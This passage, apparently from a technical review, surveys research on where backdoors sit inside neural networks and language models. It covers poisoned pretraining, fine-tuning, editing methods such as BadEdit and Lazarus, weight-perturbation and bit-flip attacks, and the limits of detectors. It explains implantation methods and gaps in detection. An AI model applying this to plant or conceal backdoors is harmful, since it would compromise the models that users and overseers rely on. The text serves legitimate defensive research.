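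No single attention head in the early layers restored more than about 3 percent, and the ten strongest together restored 20 to 25 percent, so recognition of the trigger is spread over many heads. This limits what we can learn from the Jaccard index, because heads with such small effects are unlikely to make a top-ten list. In the 8B model, the trigger heads on Lasnier and colleagues' lists are mostly in the upper third of the network. Their overlap with language heads is therefore evidence about the late stage, where the model turns to French, and does not show whether recognition reuses anything.

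Kulumba and colleagues trained probes to distinguish French from English activations. In many of the middle layers, the probes classified triggered text as English. Yet corrupting the last trigger token in the same layers stopped the switch to French, so the trigger's signal was present. Kulumba and colleagues describe this signal as orthogonal to the model's natural French direction. But they also found that this direction is poorly defined in layers 16 to 29, so the safer conclusion is only that the probes did not detect the signal.

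The MLP in the last layer restored about 62 percent of the preference for French. Lasnier and colleagues patched only attention heads, so their overlap figures exclude the component with the largest measured effect. Kulumba and colleagues believe that this MLP processes triggered and natural French in the same way. But all text passes through the last MLP, so triggered French would reuse the mechanism for natural French only if the same neurons responded to both.

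Many attention heads helped recognize the trigger, but corrupting only the last token position removed at least about 95 percent of the backdoor's effect at each layer tested. This doesn't remove the backdoor without other damage. The model predicts its next word from that position, so corrupting it can turn the output into nonsense.

The measured depth also depends on how the experimenter destroys the trigger. Restoring the last position at layer 3 recovered 1 percent of the effect when the trigger was destroyed with random noise, and 47 percent when it was replaced with common English words. Noise probably disrupts the later attention heads that would otherwise finish assembling the signal. Lasnier and colleagues used fake triggers, which resemble the common words more than the noise, and this may be why they saw the trigger form slightly earlier.

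Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) showed in *LLM Forensics* that part of a model can detect a trigger but have little effect on the response to it. They trained sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into a few learned directions called features. In layer 15 of the 8B model, one feature of the attention output identified the French trigger perfectly. But adding it to prompts without the trigger produced French only 1 percent of the time, and removing features there did not reduce the switch to French. By contrast, adding a feature of the running vector produced French 89 percent of the time, and removing a set of these features cut the rate of French on triggered prompts from 82 to 3 percent.

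The running vector should have some advantage because it includes the output of every earlier layer. Even so, the attention feature showed perfect separation but had almost no causal effect. Antoun and colleagues also found that the French and German triggers shared features in 13 of 27 eligible layers of the 8B model, but in none of the ten eligible layers of the 1B model. Lasnier and colleagues' French and German trigger heads also overlapped more in larger models, with a Jaccard index of 0.18 in the 1B model, 0.33 in the 8B model and 0.43 in the 24B model. Larger models may use more of the same parts to handle similar triggers.

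### Is a language switch a typical backdoor?

Language switching is convenient for research because it is harmless and software can identify the output language automatically. Kulumba and colleagues argue that it is also representative in one respect, because any such backdoor has to detect the trigger, carry a signal through the network and redirect the output. Antoun and colleagues expect these steps to recur in other backdoors, though not necessarily in the same layers or positions.

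Reusing existing circuits may be unusually easy for this backdoor, however, because a bilingual model must choose an output language for everything it writes. The poisoned text only has to teach it to choose French when the trigger appears. A backdoor that prints a fixed sentence also has to store that sentence. One that makes a model write harmful instructions might connect the trigger to knowledge from pretraining and weaken the refusals the model learned later, which could involve entirely different components. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors use existing circuits or need dedicated ones.

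The German trigger works even though German made up less than 1 percent of the training text, which suggests that the existing skill does not have to be strong. Kulumba and colleagues could not trace the trigger's route through the model because their measurements for German were too noisy to interpret.

### Early layers and frozen modules

Earlier evidence comes from much smaller models and a more harmful behavior. In *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, Lamparth and Reuel (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters, 24 layers) on text in which 3 percent of the passages were poisoned with a three-word trigger and, later on, a toxic sentence. They also trained toy models (338,000 parameters, three layers) on lists of positive and negative words, some with neutral words as well. In the poisoned lists, one positive word was followed by negative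 ones.

They removed each module's contribution by replacing its output with the module's average output on inputs without the trigger. In the toy models, doing this to any one MLP eliminated the backdoor. Removing the first attention layer did too, but it also made the output incoherent. Removing a later attention layer left at least part of the backdoor in place.

The backdoor in GPT-2 Medium was weak. Lamparth and Reuel define attack success as the average toxicity probability that a classifier assigns to the output, which was only 0.29 on triggered inputs, compared with 0.03 on others. Removing the MLP in layer 2, 3, 4 or 6 lowered it to between 0.13 and 0.19, whereas removing the attention in those layers left it at 0.25 or 0.26. Removing modules after layer 8 had little effect. These results are causal evidence that the backdoor depends on early MLPs. Activation patching on the toy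 models was inconclusive because patching any module removed nearly all the negative output.

The trigger's embeddings, the vectors that represent its tokens at the network's input, seem to matter as well. In a toy model, the trigger word's activations formed their own cluster after the first layer, separate from the other positive words. This clustering is only a correlation. To test causation, Lamparth and Reuel replaced two early MLPs in a clean GPT-2 Medium with simple substitutes designed to imitate the backdoor. The effects were very small, with the score on triggered inputs reaching 0.03, or 0.06 when they also altered the trigger's embeddings.

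In another experiment, parts of the network were frozen during the poisoned fine-tuning, so their weights could not change. The table compares the effect of freezing with that of removing modules after ordinary poisoned training.

| MLP layer | Attack success after removing it | Attack success after freezing it during poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.12 | 0.10 (embeddings also frozen) |
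| 13 | Little change | 0.14 |
| 16 | Little change | 0.12 |
| 22 | Little change | 0.12 |

Training tends to put the backdoor in the early MLPs, but it can also put it elsewhere. Removing a module from the finished network shows whether the backdoor uses that module, while freezing a module during training shows whether a backdoor can form without changing it. With the early MLPs and the embeddings frozen, the score was 0.10, still five times the score on inputs without the trigger. In the toy models, a backdoor also formed when every MLP was frozen, although it took 50 percent more training and was about 60 percent weaker.

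The results for layers 13, 16 and 22 are harder to explain. The ordinary backdoor hardly used these layers, yet freezing any one of them weakened the new backdoor as much as freezing layer 2 did. Lamparth and Reuel think that freezing a module changes the course of training, so the best place for the backdoor moves. Variation between training runs could also contribute, since the paper reports only one value for each setting. Whatever the reason, a weaker backdoor after freezing a layer is not evidence that the backdoor would otherwise have been in that layer.

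A frozen MLP can still take part in the backdoor, because training can change the embeddings or an earlier layer so that the MLP's response to the trigger helps produce the backdoor behavior. Freezing restricts which weights training can change, but it doesn't determine which components cause that behavior.

### Attention to the trigger

Many studies of fine-tuned backdoors look at attention weights, which determine how much information a head takes from each token. In *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, Lyu (2025) trained clean and poisoned versions of BERT, a model often used to classify text, to classify reviews by whether they were positive. In the poisoned models, some heads that normally focused on a word such as "brilliant", or on punctuation, focused on the trigger instead. Between 80 and 93 percent of poisoned models had at least one head that shifted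 from punctuation or another separator to the trigger, compared with at most 1 percent of clean models.

This pattern distinguishes the models well, but it is only a correlation. To test whether the drifting heads help cause the backdoor behavior, Lyu removed all of them, about a quarter of the model's 96 heads. Accuracy on triggered reviews rose by 22 to 32 percentage points, with the largest gains from heads in the last three layers, so the drifting heads contribute to the backdoor. But the triggers had originally succeeded at least 97 percent of the time, so most triggered reviews must still have received the wrong label after the removal.

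The attention pattern also depends on the trigger. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, note that a single-word trigger concentrates attention on one token, while a sentence-length trigger spreads it out. In poisoned versions of Llama 2, a larger model that generates text, they found a different sign of the backdoor, with many heads showing almost identical attention patterns on triggered inputs. For a word trigger, the 99th percentile of the similarity between heads rose from 0.915 on clean inputs to 0.992 on triggered ones, and it rose similarly for two subtler kinds of trigger. This is again a correlation. They measured attention from the generated words back to the prompt, so the heads may have become similar because the model was writing the attacker's output, and not because they had detected the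 trigger.

### Removing heads from fine-tuned models

In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model, to begin its answers with an extra word when a trigger phrase appeared. They then disabled one attention head at a time by forcing it to spread its attention evenly over all preceding tokens. In the layers that mattered most, disabling a single head cut attack success by 38 to 60 percent, depending on the trigger and the head.

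These effects are causal, but no particular head stands out. For the original trigger, disabling any one of the tested heads in the critical layer cut attack success by 39.8 to 43.2 percent. In a second model, which an attacker had poisoned through the human feedback used to train it, disabling a head in layer 5 or 11 cut attack success by 97 percent, averaged over all the heads in the layer. In layers 4, 6 and 7, the average was between 19 and 28 percent. If disabling nearly any head in a layer has a similar effect, the layer may be fragile as a whole, or the intervention may disrupt its output in a general way. Lin and colleagues report only attack success for these tests. Accuracy on clean inputs would help separate the two explanations.

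Further training can also change which layers a trigger depends on within the same model. As part of a defense, Lin and colleagues added two more backdoors to the poisoned Qwen model, after which the critical layer for the original trigger changed from 18 to 4. This does not show that an unchanged backdoor moved through the network, because the original trigger now tended to produce the response of the newly added backdoors.

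In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for a set of attention heads instead of a single one. According to the later conference version, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, disabling about 3 percent of the heads in a fine-tuned model, or about 30 in a model with 1,024, reduced attack success by more than 90 percent. A replication on LessWrong, *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, found similar reductions in two models but disputes what they show. The attack success score counts only one exact response, so a model that still refuses a harmless request in slightly different words is scored as if the backdoor were gone. Some of the reduction may therefore come from changes in wording while the backdoor remains.

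Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSeek*, found an even smaller set of components in a fine-tuned model with about 8 billion parameters. Removing this set, 0.42 percent of the components they searched, reduced attack success from 100 to 0.4 percent and kept more than 99 percent of the model's general performance. They describe such backdoor circuits as structurally separate from the components that serve general abilities. However, they chose the components by gradient descent, with penalties on large backdoor circuits and on overlap with the rest of the model. The ablation shows that a small removable set exists, but these penalties biased the search toward small, separate sets. Other sets might work equally well, including ones that overlap more with ordinary processing.

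### Pretraining, fine-tuning and adapters

These studies don't establish that pretraining builds a backdoor into existing circuits while fine-tuning adds a small separate one. The evidence for reuse comes from models poisoned in pretraining, and the smallest removable circuits come from fine-tuned models, but the backdoors also do different things, and the researchers searched in different ways. Lasnier and colleagues measured overlap between two lists of heads, whereas Yu, Fu and colleagues penalized overlap during the search. Isolating the effect of the training stage would require teaching the same model the same trigger and response at each stage, then applying the same tests.

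The layers that different studies identify are also hard to compare because they may handle different steps in how a backdoor works. Lamparth and Reuel's early MLPs could help recognize the trigger, while Lyu's late attention heads are closer to the final classification. A single backdoor in GAPERON has both early and late stages. So if two models have important components in different layers, that alone does not mean that training put their backdoors in different places.

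Even less is known about fine-tuning with low-rank adapters, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added beside some of them. Lamparth and Reuel suggested that putting adapters only on the attention modules should make poisoning less effective, because the MLPs would stay fixed, but they did not test this. In their toy models, a weaker backdoor still formed with every MLP frozen, which only partly supports the idea.

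When a backdoor is trained through adapters, the location of the weight changes only reflects where the adapters were placed. Lin and colleagues classify their poisoned fine-tuning as full-parameter training, so the critical layers they found may not be the same for backdoors trained through adapters. Researchers could test this by poisoning one copy of a model with full fine-tuning and another with adapters, then disabling the same components in both. This would show whether the components the backdoor depends on change along with the location of the weight changes.

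## Language models edited to contain a backdoor

With model editing, an attacker picks which layers to change and a formula calculates the changes. Three research teams used it to put backdoors in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, editing different sets of its 32 layers. *BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) changed the MLPs in layers 6 and 7, *MEGen* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) changed those in layers 4 to 8, and *DualEdit* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) changed only layer 5. All three attacks usually succeeded. *Lazare, veni foras* describes a fourth method, Lazarus, which changes only the last MLP layer of newer models.

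### A layer as a store of keys and values

BadEdit adapts a method for changing facts in a language model. The method treats an MLP layer as a store of keys and values. In Li and colleagues' example, the layer's first set of weights turns the words "CEO of Apple" into a key, and the second set retrieves a value that leads the model to write "Tim Cook". To change the fact, an editor adjusts the second set of weights so that the same key retrieves a different value. A backdoor can be another entry in this store, with a key that comes from the trigger and a value that leads to the attacker's output.

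One key is enough for a fact, but a trigger can appear in any sentence, and its key varies with the words around it. Li and colleagues therefore computed a separate key and value from each of 15 examples. If $W$ is the layer's second set of weights, they want the change $\Delta$ that makes this sum as small as possible:

$$\|(W+\Delta)K - V\| + \|(W+\Delta)K_b - V_b\|$$

Here $K$ and $V$ are keys and values the layer already stores, and $K_b$ and $V_b$ are those of the backdoor. The first term measures how badly the edited layer retrieves its old values, and the second how badly it retrieves the backdoor's. Li and colleagues represented the old keys with statistics from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text. Solving for everything at once was too difficult, so they computed one change for the backdoor and another to preserve the model's ordinary answers on the same task, then added the two.

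A toy example is a memory with one output and two weights, 2 and 0. It multiplies each weight by the matching entry of the key and adds the results, so the ordinary key (1, 0) retrieves 2. If the trigger's key is (0, 1), raising the second weight to 5 makes the trigger retrieve 5, while the ordinary key still retrieves 2. But if ordinary text also produces keys close to (0, 1), those keys will retrieve values close to 5 too. The best available change is then a compromise that gets both the old and the new values slightly wrong.

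This kind of conflict may be why some triggers work less well than others. In GPT2-XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, the attack succeeded 86 to 92 percent of the time for two common English words and 94 to 100 percent of the time for six rarer words and phrases. Li and colleagues suspect that common words have too many uses for an edit to link them reliably to one output. So even when the attacker picks the layer, the model's earlier training affects how well the backdoor works there.

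BadEdit usually spreads the change over three consecutive layers. When it edits layers 5, 6 and 7, for example, it divides the gap between the current and target values by 3, then 2, then 1. If the attacker measures the remaining gap again after each edit, each layer supplies a third of the change. An investigator who later found the backdoor spread evenly over those layers would be seeing the effect of this rule.

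The number of edited layers also determines how many weights change. Each edited matrix in GPT2-XL has about 10 million weights, so three have 31 million, or 2 percent of the model. In GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, three matrices have 200 million weights, or about 3 percent. The edit itself can be specified with far fewer numbers, because each key adds only the product of one column and one row to the matrix. BadEdit uses at most 30 keys, 15 from examples with the trigger and 15 from examples without it, so the edit to each GPT2-XL matrix takes at most 240,000 numbers to specify.

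### Side effects compared with fine-tuning

Li and colleagues compared BadEdit with ordinary fine-tuning on poisoned data. In the test below, the backdoor makes the model label movie reviews as negative. The last column gives the share of exactly correct answers on CoQA, a set of conversational questions unrelated to the reviews.

| Model | Method | Examples | Weights open to change | Attack success (%) | CoQA (%) |
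|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | No backdoor | – | – | 0 | 44.5 |
| GPT2-XL | Fine-tuning, all layers | 15 | 1.5 billion | 73.7 | 33.4 |
| GPT2-XL | Fine-tuning, all layers | 67,349 | 1.5 billion | 99.3 | 31.6 |
| GPT2-XL | Fine-tuning, first 5 layers | 67,349 | 92 million | 99.8 | 37.9 |
| GPT2-XL | BadEdit | 15 | 31 million | 100 | 44.3 |
| GPT-J | No backdoor | – | – | 0 | 55.6 |
| GPT-J | Fine-tuning, all layers | 15 | 6 billion | 95.0 | 37.5 |
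| GPT-J | Fine-tuning, all layers | 67,349 | 6 billion | 99.5 | 40.2 |
| GPT-J | Fine-tuning, first 3 layers | 67,349 | 600 million | 99.1 | 41.4 |
| GPT-J | BadEdit | 15 | 200 million | 100 | 55.5 |

BadEdit barely changed the models' scores on CoQA, while fine-tuning lowered them by 7 to 18 percentage points. On three other tasks (sorting news by topic, completing facts and giving opinions), BadEdit succeeded 96 to 100 percent of the time.

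The table gives only mixed support for the idea that BadEdit lacks side effects because it changes so little of the model. Restricting fine-tuning to a few layers halved the damage in GPT2-XL but barely reduced it in GPT-J. BadEdit's formula also explicitly protects the old keys, using a large sample of general text, while the fine-tuned models were trained only on movie reviews. Li and colleagues tested a version of fine-tuning that keeps the model's outputs close to the original ones, and it did only slightly better on CoQA when it used the full set of reviews. But the text it used to preserve the model's behavior also came from a single task. A fairer comparison would mix general text into the poisoned training data.

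BadEdit's backdoors also survived further training better than backdoors learned by fine-tuning on 15 examples. After Li and colleagues fine-tuned the edited models on the full set of clean reviews, the attack success rate was still 100 percent in GPT2-XL and 89 percent in GPT-J. In the models that had learned the backdoor by fine-tuning, the rate fell to 22 percent in GPT2-XL and zero in GPT-J.

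### Why those layers?

Li and colleagues edited layers 15 to 17 of GPT2-XL's 48 layers and layers 5 to 7 of GPT-J's 28. They chose these layers based on causal tracing, a form of activation patching that other researchers had used to find where models store facts. Like Kulumba and colleagues' procedure, causal tracing adds noise and then restores activations, but it adds the noise to the words that name a fact's subject, such as "Paris", instead of to a trigger. Li and colleagues had to rely on traces of ordinary facts because they had not yet inserted their backdoor.

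BadEdit also tested edits to other layers of GPT2-XL. Attack success was close to 100 percent for layers 15 to 35 and much lower for the first ten layers and the last five. The edits had little effect on clean accuracy at any depth. The layers identified by causal tracing therefore work, but they lie at the edge of a range of about 20 layers that work equally well. The attacker chooses where in that range to put the backdoor.

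The other editing attacks provide even less evidence for their choice of layers.

| Method | Model | Edited MLP layers | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEdit | GPT2-XL | 15–17 | Causal tracing of facts |
| BadEdit | GPT-J | 5–7 | Causal tracing of facts |
| BadEdit | Llama-2-7B, Falcon-7B | 6–7 | None |
| BadEdit | Llama-2-13B | 10–11 | None |
| MEGen | Llama-2-7B | 4–8 | None |
| DualEdit | Five models | 5 | None |
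| Lazarus | Three models | Last | Trigger easier to recognize, direct effect on the output |

Jiang and colleagues edited layer 5 in all five of their models, which have between 28 and 40 layers, and they report no comparison with other layers. They probably chose it by convention, because their attack builds on ROME, a method for editing facts that researchers commonly apply to early or early-middle layers. Qiu and colleagues used MEMIT, a version of ROME that spreads the change over several layers, and researchers commonly apply it to the same range of layers.

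### Finding a fact and changing it

The convention is based on the assumption that the best place to edit something is where the model stores it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this assumption on 652 facts in GPT-J. They traced each fact, then tried to replace it with a false one by editing a single MLP layer with ROME. Many of the facts seemed to be stored outside the layers that researchers usually edit.

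Hase and colleagues scored each edit by how far it raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible increase. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in this score, and adding the tracing result for each fact and layer raised this to 94.8 percent. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in this model, edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing placed there more strongly, with a correlation of −0.13.

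These figures are less decisive than they look. The average score was above 96 percent at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. Much of the 94.7 percent may come from the difference between the last layer and the others.

But the conclusion held up when Hase and colleagues also erased facts, strengthened them, and used three other editing methods, including two kinds of fine-tuning. Across all the tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variation on average. This left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing did help with choosing which word to edit, since ROME works better on average at the last word of the subject, which tracing had identified as important.

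Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override the information a model has accumulated in other layers. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." On this view, a successful edit shows that a layer can store a fact, even if causal tracing finds that the model currently stores it elsewhere.

### Do the results apply to backdoors?

Li and colleagues' test of different layers fits this explanation, because one backdoor worked about equally well in any of about 20 layers. Two differences make the comparison with Hase and colleagues' study less direct. Tracing can find a fact because it is already in the model before the edit, but a new backdoor is not there yet, so tracing facts can at best identify layers that hold similar kinds of information. Li and colleagues also compared average success across layers, whereas Hase and colleagues checked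 whether tracing could predict the best layer for each fact.

Results also differed in the early layers, where replacing a fact worked well even in the first layer of GPT-J, but BadEdit was weak in the first ten layers of GPT2-XL. The models and methods differ, so this may not be a general difference between facts and backdoors. One possible reason is that a backdoor has to work in any sentence, while Hase and colleagues mainly tested each edit on the prompt used to make it. In an early layer, the trigger's vector may not yet contain enough information for a single edit to produce the right output in every context.

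Poisoned models often recognize their triggers in early layers. If editing those layers generally produces weaker backdoors, then editing works best in different layers from the ones where training often puts a backdoor. An attacker who edited the layer where a poisoned model detects its trigger might then get a worse backdoor than one who picked a middle layer at random.

To test directly whether localizing a backdoor helps to remove it, an experimenter could use activation patching to find the layers that a poisoned model's learned backdoor depends on, then try to overwrite the backdoor by editing each layer in turn. Localization would be useful if the edits worked best in the layers that patching identified. Hase and colleagues' experiments on erasing facts give some reason to doubt that they would, although the experiments covered only short factual prompts and two models with at most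 6 billion parameters.

### The parts that the attacker did not edit

These backdoors also depend on weights that the attacker did not edit. BadEdit changes the value that the MLP adds at the trigger's position, but the model predicts its next word from the last position in the text. Only attention can move information between positions, so unless the trigger is the last word, attention heads in later layers must carry the new value forward. The attacker neither chose nor changed those heads, so comparing the weights before and after the edit would not reveal them.

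This could also explain why edits fail near the end of a network. No attention heads follow the last MLP, so a new value at an earlier position can't affect the next word. ROME's failure in the last layer of GPT-J and BadEdit's weakness in the last five layers of GPT2-XL may therefore result from the transformer's design rather than from where it stores information.

The edit also relies on the layers before it. Qiu and colleagues treat the trigger and the word before it as one unit, and take the key from the trigger. The backdoor is supposed to activate only when both words are present, so attention in the layers up to the edit has to combine them, because the edit adds no mechanism for doing so.

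The three teams do not report using activation patching to find out which later components their backdoors depend on. The closest evidence comes from Jiang and colleagues, who measured their edited models' attention to the trigger during a response. Attention stayed high throughout the response in models edited with their method, but faded after the first few words in models edited with earlier methods, which also more often stopped producing the attacker's output partway through. This pattern would make sense if later heads have to keep retrieving the edited value, but it is only a correlation. Attention could also stay high because the model is already writing the attacker's output.

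Edited models would be unusually well suited to activation patching because the original model is available for comparison. An experimenter could run the same triggered text through both models and copy one head's activation from the original into the edited model. Any difference between the two activations would come from the edit, so the experimenter would not need fake triggers like those Lasnier and colleagues used on poisoned models. The same experiment could show whether edited backdoors use the model's existing components, as the French trigger in GAPERON appears to.

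### Seven neurons in the last layer

Lazarus changes a much smaller share of a model's weights than BadEdit does. A team at Microsoft used it to put a backdoor in Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model that operates a computer through text commands, by changing seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in its last MLP layer. Each neuron has two sets of incoming weights and one set of outgoing weights. If each set has 4,096 weights, which is common for models of this size, the seven neurons have about 86,000 weights. That is roughly 0.001 percent of the model, compared with the 2 or 3 percent that BadEdit changes.

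| Model | Edited neurons | Examples | Attack success (%) | Average change on benign text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8 | 0.0180 |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7 | 0.0022 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0 | 0.0026 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7 | 0.0024 |

The last column gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the edit changes the model's probabilities for the next token. It is zero if nothing changes. With two possible words, a shift in their probabilities from 90 and 10 percent to 88 and 12 percent gives a divergence of about 0.002, and a shift to 83 and 17 percent gives about 0.020. The values in the column are averages, so some predictions could change by much more. In these tests, the models never produced the attacker's output without the trigger.

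The attack success rates come from the models' predictions on recorded sessions, so they might differ for an agent acting freely. To look for side effects, the team tested two edited versions of Qwen3.6-27B on competition mathematics, where accuracy fell by at most 4.2 percentage points. On 88 computer tasks, the edited versions each completed 37, compared with 41 for the original. The models had only one attempt at each task, so this difference could be due to chance.

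We can infer little from the number seven about how compact a learned backdoor would be, because Lazarus assigns one neuron to each token of the attacker's output. The team used the same test output in both models, so Qwen3.6-27B presumably needs only six neurons because it splits the text into one token fewer.

The team also chose the last layer in advance. They expected the trigger to be easiest to recognize there, where the model has processed the text most fully, and an edit to that layer has the most direct effect on the next token. These are good reasons for an attacker to choose the last layer, but they are not evidence that training would put a backdoor there.

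Lazarus can use the last layer, where ROME fails, because Lazarus acts at the position from which the model predicts the next token. This requires earlier layers to have already brought information about the trigger to that position. The team checked this by training linear probes on the vectors that enter the last MLP in unedited models. The probes could often distinguish text with the trigger from text without it, even on new tasks. Part of their accuracy came from the surrounding text, since probes given only the text before the trigger still did better than chance.

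BadEdit therefore depends heavily on unedited attention heads after the edit, while Lazarus depends on unedited layers before it. In Lazarus, removing the seven neurons would stop the attack, so they are a valid causal location for the backdoor. But disrupting whichever earlier components carry the trigger's signal should also stop it, and the team did not choose those components.

### What counts as dormant

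The Microsoft team call a set of neurons dormant if switching them all off causes little average change in the model's next-token probabilities on benign text. The seven neurons were dormant in this sense before the edit. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, called a neuron dormant when its output was zero. Under the Microsoft team's definition, a neuron can be active and still be dormant, for example because its output has little effect on the rest of the network.

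The definition applies to the set of neurons as a whole, so the test can find neurons that compensate for each other. Hong and colleagues could miss these because they silenced one filter at a time.

Even by this stricter test, the last layer has a lot of spare capacity. The team could switch off 128 of its neurons at once in both Nemotron-Terminal-8B and Qwen3.6-27B while keeping the average divergence below 0.001. This result applies only to the kinds of text they tested, so a neuron that matters for a rare language or an unusual programming task could look dormant in their sample.

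### Detecting the edited neurons

An inspector can look for signs of an edit this concentrated without a copy of the original model. The team's detector searches the last MLP layer for outliers by comparing the overall size of each neuron's three sets of weights with those of the other neurons. It then takes the neuron with the largest outgoing weights and checks whether they point toward a single token in the model's vocabulary, as they would if the neuron were there to produce that token. It also checks whether the neuron's two sets of incoming weights point in nearly the same direction, which is a side effect of how Lazarus builds its neurons.

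Together, these checks flagged 91.4 percent of edited models and 9.7 percent of clean ones. The most informative single check was whether the outgoing weights pointed toward one token. Alone, it flagged 77.1 percent of edited models at the same false-alarm rate.

The test set was small. The detector missed three of the 35 edited models and wrongly flagged three of the 31 clean ones. All the edited models were variants of the same three base models, and the team split the variants between training and testing, so the detector had probably been trained on close relatives of most of the edited models in the test. It might do worse on an unfamiliar base model. False alarms would also be a problem in practice. If one in every thousand public models contained such an edit, the detector would raise about a hundred false alarms for each backdoor it found.

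The detector also benefits from being designed for a known location. It examines only the last MLP layer, so it would miss a BadEdit backdoor in layers 5 to 7. The team acknowledge that they tested it only on Lazarus-type edits. They also asked two general-purpose language models to inspect each model's weights without any hint about the location. GPT-6 Astra identified 73 percent of the edited models and wrongly flagged only one of the 103 clean ones. Claude Opus 5.5 identified 56 percent and wrongly flagged two. But Astra reached no decision on nearly all the clean models, and Opus classified 41 percent of the edited ones as clean.

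If the original model is available, subtracting its weights from the edited model's would expose either kind of edit. The difference would be confined to two or three matrices for BadEdit and to a few neurons for Lazarus. Fine-tuning the edited model before publishing it would make the comparison harder, because it can change nearly every weight slightly. The Microsoft team expect Lazarus neurons to stand out even then, because a few sets of weights will have changed a lot. BadEdit spreads its change over millions of weights, so no single neuron has to stand out. An inspector might have more success looking for a pattern across a whole matrix, because at most 30 keys determine BadEdit's change to it.

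## Backdoors optimized by gradient descent under limits on which weights may change

BadEdit calculates its weight changes with a formula. Other attackers use gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure behind ordinary training, but limit which weights it can change or how much it can change each one. Lamparth and Reuel, for example, froze parts of GPT-2 during poisoning. Ordinary poisoning uses gradient descent and is also free to put the backdoor anywhere, and these attacks help separate the effects of the two.

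### Many small changes or a few large ones

Suppose the target class's score is a weighted sum of the activations of 1,000 neurons. On a triggered input, ten neurons have an activation of 3 and the other 990 have an activation of 1. The backdoor works if the score rises by 10. Raising a weight increases the score by the size of the change times the neuron's activation.

If no weight may change by more than 0.01, then changing all of them by the maximum raises the score by

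$$0.01 \times (10 \times 3 + 990 \times 1) = 10.2$$

This is barely enough, so at least 980 of the 1,000 weights have to change. If only five weights may change, the best five belong to strongly active neurons, and each has to change by $10/(5 \times 3)$, or about 0.67.

With neither limit, gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its neuron's activation. The ten weights of the strongly active neurons rise by about 0.028 each and the other 990 by about 0.009, so the weakly active neurons supply more than 90 percent of the increase. In this example, gradient descent spreads the backdoor even without a cap on the size of each change. A loose cap doesn't force the change to spread either. If each weight could change by up to 1, four weights would be enough, although gradient descent would still change all 1,000.

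### A limit on the size of each change

Garg, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?*, limited how much each weight could change. They started with a trained classifier and added a triggered copy of every training example to the training data. They then trained the classifier to give the attacker's label on the triggered copies and its original answers on the clean examples. After each step, they moved any weight outside its permitted range back to the nearest limit.

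The table gives their results for ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. The trigger was a black patch in the corner, and the original network's clean accuracy was 91.5 percent.

| Largest change allowed | Attack success (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | Evenness of the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 18.1 | 86.8 | 2.1 |
| 0.005 | 90.6 | 87.3 | 2.0 |
| 0.01 | 99.8 | 89.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.02 | 99.95 | 90.0 | 1.4 |
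| No limit | 99.98 | 90.2 | 1.4 |

The last column is a calculation from their figures. For any list of changes $\delta_i$, the effective number of changes is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i |\delta_i|\right)^2}{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

This equals 10 for ten equal changes and is close to 1 for one large change and nine tiny ones. Garg and colleagues report both sums (the second as a square root) only as percentages of the same quantities for the original weights, so the column shows the effective number of changes divided by the effective number of original weights. A value of 2 means that the changes are spread about twice as evenly as the original weights.

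The changes were more even than the original weights in every row, and a tighter cap made them more even. The pattern was the same in the two deeper networks, with 32 and 56 layers. Even with no cap, no weight in ResNet-20 changed by more than about 0.05, so the largest caps restricted little.

Deeper networks also needed smaller changes. At a cap of 0.002, attack success was 18 percent with 20 layers, 37 percent with 32 and 75 percent with 56. This is consistent with many small changes adding up, because a deeper network has more weights to change. Small changes in successive layers can also amplify one another.

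However, the change can spread differently in two networks with the same cap. Garg and colleagues also put backdoors in two kinds of text classifier, using a single added word as the trigger and a cap of 0.01. Attack success was at least 92 percent in every case. In the recurrent network, which reads the text word by word, evenness was about 1.5 to 1.6. In the convolutional network it was below 0.1, so a small part of the weights accounted for most of the change. Both networks had the same cap, trigger and training sentences, so the difference must come from the networks or how they train.

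These figures measure the weight footprint, and some of the changes may have been needed only to preserve clean accuracy. Garg and colleagues did not remove components to find out which ones the backdoor depended on.

### A limit on the number of changes

Rakin, He and Fan (2019) designed *TBT* (Targeted Bit Trojan) to change as few weights as possible. They assumed that the attacker alters a running network by flipping individual bits in the computer's memory, so each additional change makes the attack harder.

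From the final layer's weights into the target class, they selected those with the largest gradients, usually about 150. They designed a trigger that strongly activates the neurons feeding those weights, then used gradient descent to adjust only those weights. The objective was much the same as Garg and colleagues used, training the network to give correct answers on clean images and the target class on triggered ones.

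On CIFAR-10, the original network, a ResNet-18, had a clean accuracy of 91.9 percent.

| Weights changed | Bits flipped | Attack success (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37 | 79.7 | 79.5 |
| 24 | 84 | 91.9 | 82.3 |
| 97 | 413 | 93.2 | 89.1 |
| 188 | 803 | 95.6 | 89.2 |

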